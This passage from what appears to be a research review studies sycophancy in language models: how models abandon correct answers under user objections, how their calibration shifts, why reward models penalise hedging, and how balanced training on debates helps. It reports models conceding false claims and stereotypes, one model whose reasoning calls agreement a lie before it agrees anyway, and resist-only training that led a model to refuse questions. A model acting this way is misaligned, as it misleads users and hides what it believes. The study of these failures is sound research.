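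The increase in OLMo 3 didn't come from examples of giving in. Only 4% of its preference data consists of conversations with several turns, and a search found only 11 examples out of about 260,000 in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected answer did what the user asked. Preference data that looks neutral can evidently make a model much more likely to give in.

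### The same argument with and without a user

If a model gives in because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one, it should judge arguments equally badly when nobody is objecting to it. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this with eight post-trained models in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, each with its own reasoning. In one condition, a model had already answered, and the user presented the other model's reasoning as a rebuttal. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and was asked to pick the more accurate one.

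The table shows how often five of the models chose the opposing answer when their original answer had been correct.

| Model | Argument from the user | Arguments side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |

All of the eight models except GPT-4o mini gave up correct answers more often when the argument came from the user, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 was not statistically significant. The self-correction blind spot is a similar effect, in which models react differently to the same words depending on who seems to have written them.

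Giving extra weight to a user's view didn't make the models more accurate, though some extra weight could be reasonable because a person who bothers to object may know something. Kim and Khashabi took the share of wrong answers that a model replaced with the user's and subtracted the share of correct answers that it abandoned. The difference was 24.6 points for side-by-side comparison and 21.1 for the full rebuttal.

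Rebuttals with more reasoning were more persuasive. Models adopted the opposing answer 56% of the time when the rebuttal contained the full reasoning, 43% when half of the reasoning was missing and 24% when a neutrally worded message gave only the answer. But they switched most often, 85% of the time, when the user wrote "The answer should be C" with no reasoning, and the benefit fell to 17.1 points. They may have read that sentence as an instruction.

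All eight models had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show at which stage the difference arises. It does show that most of them could judge an argument better than their behaviour in conversation suggested. Filtering out reply threads could still have weakened that judgement, since Llama 3.3 70B rejected 43% of its correct answers even in the side-by-side comparison. But a general weakness at evaluating arguments wouldn't explain why models do worse when a user is present.

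### Released models under longer pressure

Tang and colleagues used a harder test than a single objection. They had Claude Sonnet 5 play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, replying to what the tested model had just said and choosing from 24 kinds of argument. One hundred conversations began with questions that assume something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 began with requests for advice based on a stereotype. They counted a model as having collapsed once it stated the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth in its own words.

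| Model | False claims: within 5 turns | False claims: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include two to eight questions per model that it never answered correctly in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, but a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

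Persistent objections kept working late in the conversation. After 20 turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed on 42 of the false claims, but it collapsed on 7 of those in the last five turns. On ChangeMyView, no challenger who replied to the same poster six or more times won a delta. Some of the difference may come from the arguments, because the simulated user had to make a new one every turn and human challengers often don't. When four fixed follow-up messages replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false claims within five turns instead of 50%.

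However, the models' positions slipped more often after emotional appeals (44%) than after appeals to logic (20%) or plain objections (22%). Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of collapses. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply.

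All four models resisted stereotypes better than they resisted false claims. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because safety training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches them to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, post-training can teach a model to maintain its position when developers make that a goal.

### What the stages imply for missing threads

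These results count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a shortage of arguments in pretraining data directly makes models drop their answers. The pretraining data for OLMo 3 has no Reddit portion, and SmolLM3's includes text from DCLM, whose quality filter favours questions with a single good answer. If the hypothesis were right, models pretrained on such data should give in to bare objections before post-training. The 7–8-billion-parameter base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly did not give in.

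Pretraining could still matter less directly. Llama's base model adopted a named alternative equally often whether its own answer was firm or shaky, so it seemed not to have learned when an objection deserves a change of mind. Threads like Ana's contain examples of this. The gap might do little harm until a model has to answer a user who disagrees with it, and post-training might then have no good habit to build on.

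The problem more likely starts in SFT, because models already give in to bare objections by the end of that stage. Most SFT examples teach a model to do what the latest user message asks, which is also the right response to the many objections in chat logs that only clarify a request. A model could easily learn to treat "I think the answer is B" as another request to follow, which would explain why naming an alternative works so well even against firmly held answers. If this is the cause, SFT examples of assistants defending correct answers should help more than extra forum threads in pretraining. Nobody has tested this explanation by adding such examples to the pipelines studied here or removing them.

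Missing reply threads are a poor explanation for how preference training changes a model's tendency to give in to objections. At that stage, OLMo 3 became much more likely to give in, while Tülu 3 became less likely, and OLMo 3's increase came from data with almost no disputes. Adding disputes might still counteract the increase.

Yao et al. and Yang et al. both compared stages of the same pipelines, so their results can show when a model starts to give in. Neither group varied the number of threads in the training data, so the results can't show whether the same SFT would have had a weaker effect on a base model trained on more threads.

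## Confidence under challenge: what happens to calibration

When an objection lowers a model's confidence without changing its answer, the model should sound less certain. To judge whether its confidence fell by the right amount, we need a measure of calibration and a standard for how much the objection should have lowered it.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
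|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of these gaps without their signs:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.125.$$

With the signs left in, the result is +0.085, which means the model is overconfident on average. But in this figure, the underconfidence in the first row cancels some of the overconfidence in the others.

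Researchers measure a model's confidence either from the probabilities it assigns to its answers or by asking it for a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used stated numbers and found an average confidence of 88% with an accuracy of 79%. The gap was larger on harder questions, as it is in people. Stated numbers may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links them more closely to whether the model is committed to its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

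Most measurements of calibration cover only a model's first answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) calculates calibration error at every turn of a conversation, and warns that users' feedback can mislead models and make their calibration worse.

### How far an objection should move a calibrated speaker

Suppose Ben disputes 80% of the wrong claims he reads and 30% of the right ones. If Ana's confidence in her claim is $c$, then after Ben objects it should be

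$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.3\,c}{0.3\,c + 0.8\,(1-c)}.$$

If she was 90% sure, this gives $0.27/0.35 \approx 0.77$, so she should keep her answer and sound less certain. If she was 60% sure, it gives $0.18/0.50 = 0.36$. The pasta takes either more time or less, so she should now switch. The break-even point is about 0.73. (With four possible answers, one with a probability of 0.36 might still be the best available.)

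In both cases, Ben's objection multiplies the odds that Ana is right by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$, so the cases differ only in how firm Ana is.

How much Ana should update depends on the ratio of the two rates. If Ben disputed everything he read, his objection shouldn't change Ana's confidence. If he usually objects to mistakes, his silence should raise her confidence from 0.90 to about 0.97. If a second reader with the same habits independently objects after Ben does, her confidence should fall further, from 0.77 to 0.56, but Ben repeating his objection should hardly change it.

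A chatbot normally has no information about how often a particular user disputes right answers and how often they dispute wrong ones. It has to estimate this from past examples, and reply threads are one possible source of them.

### A visible answer and a contrary adviser

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models how reliable the objector was. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They recorded the probability of each option and rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy.

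In a second prompt, researchers gave the model advice from a fictitious language model that had supposedly answered the same question, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer matched the model's first answer, chose the other option, or was masked. The prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't run this comparison on people, because people remember their first answers.

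With two options, an adviser who is right 70% of the time disputes 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, so the formula used for Ana also gives the correct final confidence here. The table shows the average signed difference between the model's final confidence in its first answer and that correct value.

| Adviser's answer | Model's first answer hidden | Model's first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
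| Masked | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Same as the model's | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposite | −0.300 | +0.086 |

The top row isolates the effect of seeing the earlier answer, which made the model much more confident than it should have been. Across all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. This gap overstates its reluctance to change its answer, because a model that can't see its first answer has to answer again from scratch and will sometimes choose the other option by chance. The confidence figures are better evidence, since the model was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden and the advice was masked.

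Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer, so it was not just copying. In another test, they told the model that the initial answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer about as often when the answer was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). The extra confidence seems to depend on the answer being the model's own, much like the blind spot that Tsui found for a model's own errors.

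The model also gave too much weight to opposing advice. When its answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the formula allows, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. After opposing advice, the model switched its answer 85.0% of the time when that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible.

The overreaction is easier to see in the thresholds for switching. On a two-option question, a calibrated model should switch when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma's answer was hidden and the adviser was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, Gemma switched more often than not at any confidence below 0.77. The threshold was 0.92 for advisers who were right 60% of the time and 0.96 for those who were right 70% of the time.

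The condition closest to a chat is the one in which the model can see its answer and someone disagrees. Here the two biases pull in opposite directions. The Gemma scores look good only because the biases nearly cancel in Gemma 3 12B (+0.086) and Gemma 3 27B (+0.007). If developers trained away only the attachment to earlier answers, the Gemma models would probably give in more. GPT-4o ended up far too unsure of its first answer (−0.250) and switched 84% of the time.

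Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, since a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. But they suggest that training on human feedback could have made the models too deferential to contrary advice, and they propose testing models without that training. Every model they used had been through post-training, so the training stage at which either bias begins is unknown. The advice also came from another model rather than the user, and the prompt explicitly allowed the model to change its answer.

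### When the opinion belongs to the user

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) varied who held the opinion. They asked models for probabilities on questions without a clear answer, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They then added that a person with a common first name believed in one outcome, or replaced the name with "I". Any further shift in probability when "I" replaces the name comes from the user being the source.

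The table gives the shifts in log-odds towards the stated belief. A shift of 0.08 raises a probability of 50% to 52%, and a shift of 1.16 raises it to 76%.

| Model | Shift for a named person | Further shift for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
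| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |

All the models shifted by a statistically significant amount in response to the user's opinion, but only GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so when the opinion was attributed to a named person. GPT-4o mini responds to anyone's opinion, and only slightly more to the user's. The two small Llama models respond almost entirely to the user, which is hard to defend as weighing evidence.

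Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities fit together. Each model estimated the chance of an outcome $X$ and the chance of seeing some evidence $E$ if $X$ did or didn't happen. From these they calculated what the model should believe after seeing the evidence,

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))},$$

and compared it with what the model said. When a model had already moved too far towards an outcome, a user who believed in that outcome made its error worse. When it hadn't moved far enough, the user's opinion usually made the error smaller.

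That pattern follows almost from the definitions, since raising a number that is already too high can only make it less accurate. A more serious problem is that $P^*$ leaves out the user's opinion, so Ana's justified drop from 0.90 to 0.77 would count as an error of 0.13. The comparison between a named person and the user is more informative because it doesn't assume that opinions are worthless.

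A model can become more consistent without learning how much weight to give an opinion, as happened with one of their remedies. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent estimates, using the same targets whether the prompt contained no opinion, a named person's opinion or the user's. The extra shift toward an opinion when it came from the user rather than a named person fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward a named person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model now deferred to both.

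### Overconfidence after post-training

Base models are often well calibrated before anyone challenges their answers. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested seven Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the post-trained versions. Accuracy barely changed. For the largest Gemma model, it fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. On GPQA, another hard set of questions, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

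This counts somewhat against the idea that missing threads make models overconfident. Gemma's and Qwen's pretraining data was good enough for calibrated first answers, whatever it lacked. It may still have lacked what a model needs to revise its confidence after a reply, but these benchmarks don't test that kind of revision.

Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost calibration by blending the weights of the two versions of a model. In the simplest form,

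$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post-trained}}.$$

A blend of Llama 3.1 8B with $\lambda = 0.7$ had a calibration error of 0.065 on GPQA, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model, and was also more accurate (33.0% against 29.1%). Nobody seems to have challenged a blended model's answers to see whether it also responds better to objections, though the experiment would take few resources.

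The chat format also contributes to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is. A method that exploits this format reduced overconfidence and narrowed the gap with base models without changing the weights. This fits the finding that Gemma's extra confidence disappeared when the answer was presented as another model's.

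### Why reward models discourage doubt

Reward models may be part of why post-trained models are overconfident. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, even for answers the dataset marked as the worse ones.

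It's less clear how much damage this does in ordinary training. Leng and colleagues say that reinforcement learning with a standard reward model made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets, each tested with and without written-out reasoning. When some training prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored both the number and the answer, the error rose in nine of the twelve.

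Their simplest fix changes the reward. Let $\hat r$ be the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\bar r$ a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The new reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 from the reward of an answer that scores one point below. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error for direct answers was 0.46 before reinforcement learning. It was 0.55 after reinforcement learning with confidence prompts and a standard reward model, and 0.35 when the reward was adjusted for confidence in this way.

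The same bias applies to doubt expressed in words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had a reward model score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with phrases such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and answers with phrases such as "I think" −1.86. In the human preference data, hedges also appeared slightly more often in rejected texts (5.02%) than in preferred ones (4.47%). Base models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and models trained on human feedback did the reverse.

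Participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty, so readers don't treat a plain statement as neutral either.

Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four more recent ones. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one dropped by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

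Fein and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly. The models then favoured the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the models' activations reduced the bias against hedging. The same method couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones, or causing other problems.

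Together, these two biases could discourage calibrated replies to objections. A calibrated model whose confidence has fallen from 0.90 to 0.77 should say something like "I still think it takes longer, though I'm less sure now". That reply both disagrees with the user and hedges. Repeating the answer without a hedge avoids the penalty for hedging, and giving in may earn the reward for agreement. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments scored replies to an objection, but it would help explain why models seem to swing between repeating their answer flatly and giving in.

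### What threads could add

No published study seems to connect the loss of reply threads to calibration, so any link is conjecture. Zhou and colleagues come closest by suggesting, without testing it, that training on podcasts, news transcripts and "peer conversations" could give models more ways to express uncertainty.

Even without reply threads, training data probably contains plenty of hedges. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports that 23% of sentences in a labelled Wikipedia dataset expressed uncertainty, as did 17% in a set of biomedical articles. There don't appear to be comparable figures for forums, so it is unclear whether threads contain more.

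Edited text rarely shows the same person's confidence before and after a reply. In a thread, someone may respond to an objection by writing that they are "less sure now" and say nothing more. From enough exchanges like these, a model could learn roughly how much an unexplained doubt should count compared with specific evidence, such as the boiling temperature of water at 3,000 metres. A pipeline that stores the messages separately keeps the hedges but loses the change in confidence.

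Even complete threads would be poor training data for calibration. People seldom put a number on their confidence, and those who are persuaded aren't necessarily right. Kumaran and colleagues point out that humans also become more confident in a choice once they have made it. A model could learn that habit from threads in which people defend whatever they said first.

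## Training on argued dialogues: persuasion-balanced training

If models handle objections badly because they have seen too few arguments, training them on more arguments should help. Nobody appears to have tested this by fine-tuning a current assistant on human reply threads and then challenging its answers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did something similar with artificial arguments in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two language models argue about trivia questions, then trained models on the results. They call the method persuasion-balanced training because it teaches a model to keep its answer in some cases and change it in others.

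### From a debate to training pairs

The debaters were two small instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each first answered the question alone, because otherwise the model that answered second usually copied the first answer, even if it would have answered differently on its own, which left nothing to debate.

After that, a model wrote several replies to the same message, each under a different instruction. The persuader's instructions were to use logic, emotion or its own credibility. For the model being persuaded, one instruction was never to change its answer, and another was that the other model was always right. Each reply started its own branch, so a debate grew into a tree, like a forum thread. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

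Each reply $y$ then received a score,

$$s(y) = c(y) + \sum_{y' \text{ answering } y} s(y'),$$

where $c(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply therefore earns points for being right and for leading to right answers further down.

In this invented and simplified tree, models A and B answer the question "At roughly what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" The correct answer is 90 °C. Model A begins with 90 °C and model B with 100 °C.

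| Reply | Answer | Own point | Points from below | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its answer | 90 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| – B then changes its answer | 90 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| – B then keeps its answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives in | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two replies to the same message form a preference pair if their answers differ, and the higher-scoring one is preferred. A's two replies (scored 2 and 0) form a pair that trains the model to resist persuasion, while B's (scored 1 and 0) form one that trains it to accept persuasion.

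The formula can reward a model for rejecting a correction. Suppose A starts with 100 and B with 90, which is correct. If A accepts the correction, the models agree, the branch ends and A's reply scores 1. If A insists on 100, B gets to answer, and two replies of "90" from B would give A's mistake a score of 2, so training on this pair would teach A to be stubborn. It's unclear how many pairs this affected, but it can't have been the usual case, because the trained Llama models did get better at accepting corrections.

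Pairs that taught resistance outnumbered pairs that taught acceptance, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some to balance the two. The training set contained 3,554 pairs. They used LoRA to fine-tune both debaters and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, first on the preferred replies alone and then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained versions on only the resistance pairs or only the acceptance pairs.

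### Holding an answer under pressure

In one test, another model argued for a false answer over several rounds. In a second test, the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The results are averages for Llama 3.1 70B over three training runs.

| Version | False answers adopted | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
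| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The resist-only version adopted the fewest false answers, but its accuracy was poor from the start. In some runs it had learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

Balanced training helped the smaller models less. The average rate of adopting false answers fell from 54.4% to 38.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 44.0% to 41.8% for Mistral. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the rate rose from 32.8% to 44.8% for Llama and from 31.1% to 55.2% for Mistral.

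The steady 73% after "Are you sure?" is impressive but ambiguous. *Room to Reconsider* gives a formula that helps. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, abandons a share $k$ of its right answers and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

The original Llama lost 33 points, so it must have abandoned at least 45% of its right answers. The balanced version gained 0.2 points. It could have done so by almost never changing an answer, keeping every right one and correcting 1% of the wrong ones, or by abandoning 10% of its right answers and correcting 28% of its wrong ones.

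The length of the replies may matter too. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues capped most replies at 80 tokens. *Room to Reconsider* tested a similar bare objection on Qwen3 4B with two reply limits. With 96 tokens, the model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, without any training. Giving models room to finish their reasoning might therefore achieve some of what balanced training did. But the original Llama's 33-point loss is far larger than any loss in that study, so short replies probably explain only part of it.

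### Why one-sided training fails

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also built a test that requires both skills. In half of the debates, the model's earlier answer is right and the other model argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the model's earlier answer is wrong and the other model argues for the right one. Each cell in the table gives the share of right answers kept, followed by the share of wrong answers corrected.

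| Version | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% / 66% | 27% / 59% | 55% / 62% |
| Accept-only | 21% / 63% | 28% / 57% | 42% / 66% |
| Resist-only | 65% / 22% | 55% / 19% | 51% / 14% |
| Balanced | 53% / 59% | 62% / 60% | 80% / 69% |

Averaged over the three models and both halves, balanced training raised accuracy from 48.9% to 63.9%.

Resist-only training fails because a model can fit the data while ignoring the argument. If a share $q$ of the training examples call for holding firm, then "never change your answer" is right in a share $q$ of them, and "always change it" is right in $1-q$. When $q = 1$, the first rule is always right, so training gives the model no incentive to learn anything else. When $q = 0.5$, each rule is right only half the time, so the model has to learn to tell good challenges from bad ones to do better.

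After resist-only training, Llama 3.1 70B was slightly worse than before even at keeping right answers, perhaps because of the refusals. After balanced training it kept 80% of them, so the examples of giving in seem to have made it better at resisting.

This matters for pipelines that keep objections and drop concessions. Dolma's length filter does something similar, since it favours long arguments over short admissions. By analogy, a model trained on such text should become stubborn rather than sycophantic. But the analogy is loose, because nobody labels replies in pretraining text as better or worse, and forum users who refuse to change their minds are often wrong, whereas the model that holds out in the resist-only data is meant to be right.

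The opposite imbalance is also easy to create. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning on arithmetic problems in which the user always gives the correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm wrong answers too. Training on chat logs may have a similar effect, because many of the objections in them only clarify a request.

### What decides whether the trained model gives in

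To find out what the balanced model responds to, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked at debates in which Llama 3.1 8B either adopted the other model's answer or repeated its own. They trained a logistic regression to predict its choice from six features, including how confident each side sounded and whether the other model's answer was correct.

The regression's predictions were correct 96.4% of the time. Only two features were significant, the log-probabilities that the model assigned to its own answer and to the rival one. With these two alone, accuracy was still 95.9%. Their weights were equal and opposite (0.36 and −0.36), so the prediction depends on the difference between the two log-probabilities, which Yao and colleagues measured as firmness. In their tests, most post-trained models changed even firm answers when a user named an alternative. Whether the balanced model changes its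 answer seems to depend instead on how firm that answer is.

That is an improvement, but it isn't the same as weighing reasons. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured the probabilities before or after the model read the other side's argument. If it was before, the argument hardly mattered, and the model would reject a true correction it rated improbable, however good the explanation. It would also accept a falsehood it rated probable, which might be why the smaller models did worse on popular misconceptions.

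The even split between resisting and accepting also assumes that challenges are right half the time. A model that learned this would give in too readily to users who are usually wrong, and not readily enough to experts.

### Debates between a strong and a weak model

A model's response to objections also affects the other participants in a discussion. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with the weaker 8B version on 1,000 trivia questions. The models answered each question separately, then discussed it for up to four turns.

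Before training, the pair's final accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the stronger model went first. The model that goes first is also the first to read the other's answer, and the stronger model often adopted its partner's mistake. After the 70B model received balanced training, the gap shrank to about 2 points and the pair's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. The effect carried over to a set of yes-or-no questions requiring common sense and multi-step reasoning, where the gap fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

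The conversations are less impressive. In 11 of the 20 that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues read closely, the trained model tried to persuade its partner partly by repeating itself. Both models made claims such as "I am 100% confident", which don't help with calibration. They also lost track of who had said what. After one model argued that Steve Cram was the answer to a question about running, its partner agreed and claimed to have been right about Cram all along.

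### The model needs to know who is right

An older method used no arguments. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. Each prompt introduced a made-up professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, but the correct response depended only on whether the claim was true.

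After a short round of fine-tuning, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with all such users.

In these examples, the professor's opinion has no connection with the truth, so a calibrated model should ignore it. Training on them is useful for teaching a model to ignore unsupported opinions, but it can't teach the model when to change its mind, because the data contains no reasons, second turns or concessions.

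Wei and colleagues removed every claim that the model couldn't classify correctly without the professor, a step that matters for any attempt to train on arguments. They reasoned that if a model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, the correct responses follow no pattern it can learn, so it learns to respond at random. A 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically without this step and almost perfectly with it.

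The same limitation seems to affect balanced training. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called DuET-PD, in which a user tries to change a model's answer over three turns. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions, some about academic knowledge and others about safety, where only one option is harmless. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the user's arguments. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, either on resisting bad arguments or on a mixture that also included accepting good ones.

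| Version | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Told to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist-only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

The balanced version was close to ideal on safety questions, but on knowledge questions it still abandoned almost three quarters of its right answers. This is probably because a model can often recognise a harmless option, whereas the original Llama knew the answer to only 37% of the knowledge questions and so had little basis for holding its position when someone argued with it. Training also raised the model's accuracy on safety questions before any argument from 72% to 89%, so part of what it learned was which options are safe.

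*Room to Reconsider* offers more direct evidence that the limiting factor is knowing whether the first answer is right. Adding a direction to Qwen3 4B's activations stopped the model from abandoning right answers but also cut its corrections of wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying this change only when the first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points. When the researchers had to estimate from the model's activations whether it was right, the gain was at most 0.4 points.

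### How far balancing removes the trade-off

Ma and colleagues tested balanced training on more models and found that it only partly works. They trained four small models with DPO to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong ones when given evidence, or to do both. Training for both worked well for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about obscure people and things: the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 46.9 points, and the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown a reference note rose by 13.5 points. On algebra problems, however, the share of right answers it abandoned rose by 11.1 points after the same training.

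Joint training worked least well on Qwen3 8B, improving both behaviours on only one of four datasets. Before training, this model already resisted pressure fairly well, abandoning 17% of its right answers on average. Even training aimed only at resistance made it yield more on all four datasets. Balanced data may therefore help most with models that are very easy to sway.

Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 were the same. This fits a result from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which compared open models with and without simple remedies for sycophancy, such as warnings in the prompt. The rate at which the models adopted users' wrong answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the rate at which they adopted right answers from sources.

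Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate the two behaviours with different rewards. For each question, they generated two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers. A user then asserted one of the answers, with more or less authority. The main reward compared the model's reply $y$ with the reply $b$ that it gave to the same evidence when no user was pressing it,

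$$R_{\text{pressure}} = 1 - P(y \text{ contradicts } b),$$

where a separate language model estimates the probability. Other rewards checked that the reply followed the evidence. Because the right response switches when the evidence does, a model can't succeed by always agreeing or by never changing its answer.

Five models trained this way adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user about 16 points less often, including under kinds of pressure that weren't in the training data. They still did so 53% to 64% of the time. The method didn't make them better at challenging a false premise in a question. Mohsin and colleagues report that the supervised fine-tuning at the start of their method made the models worse at telling the two passages apart, until the rewards corrected this. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the reported score is negative, which is impossible under the paper's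 definition of the measure.

This design resembles Ana's thread more than the trivia debates do, because the evidence determines the right response. It also works on questions of opinion, since the rewards can be assigned without knowing which answer is true. But the user only asserts authority and never gives a reason, so the model doesn't learn what to do when the user's argument is better than its own.

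### Sycophancy that passes through neutral data

Developers who want more arguments than forums provide could generate them with a language model. But the generated dialogues may carry that model's habits, even when nobody can see those habits in the text.

OLMo 3 shows how this can happen. It became much more likely to give in after training on preference data with almost no disputes in it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces most of the increase to pairs in which one model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. If $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two writers give to an answer $y$, the reward that best explains such data is

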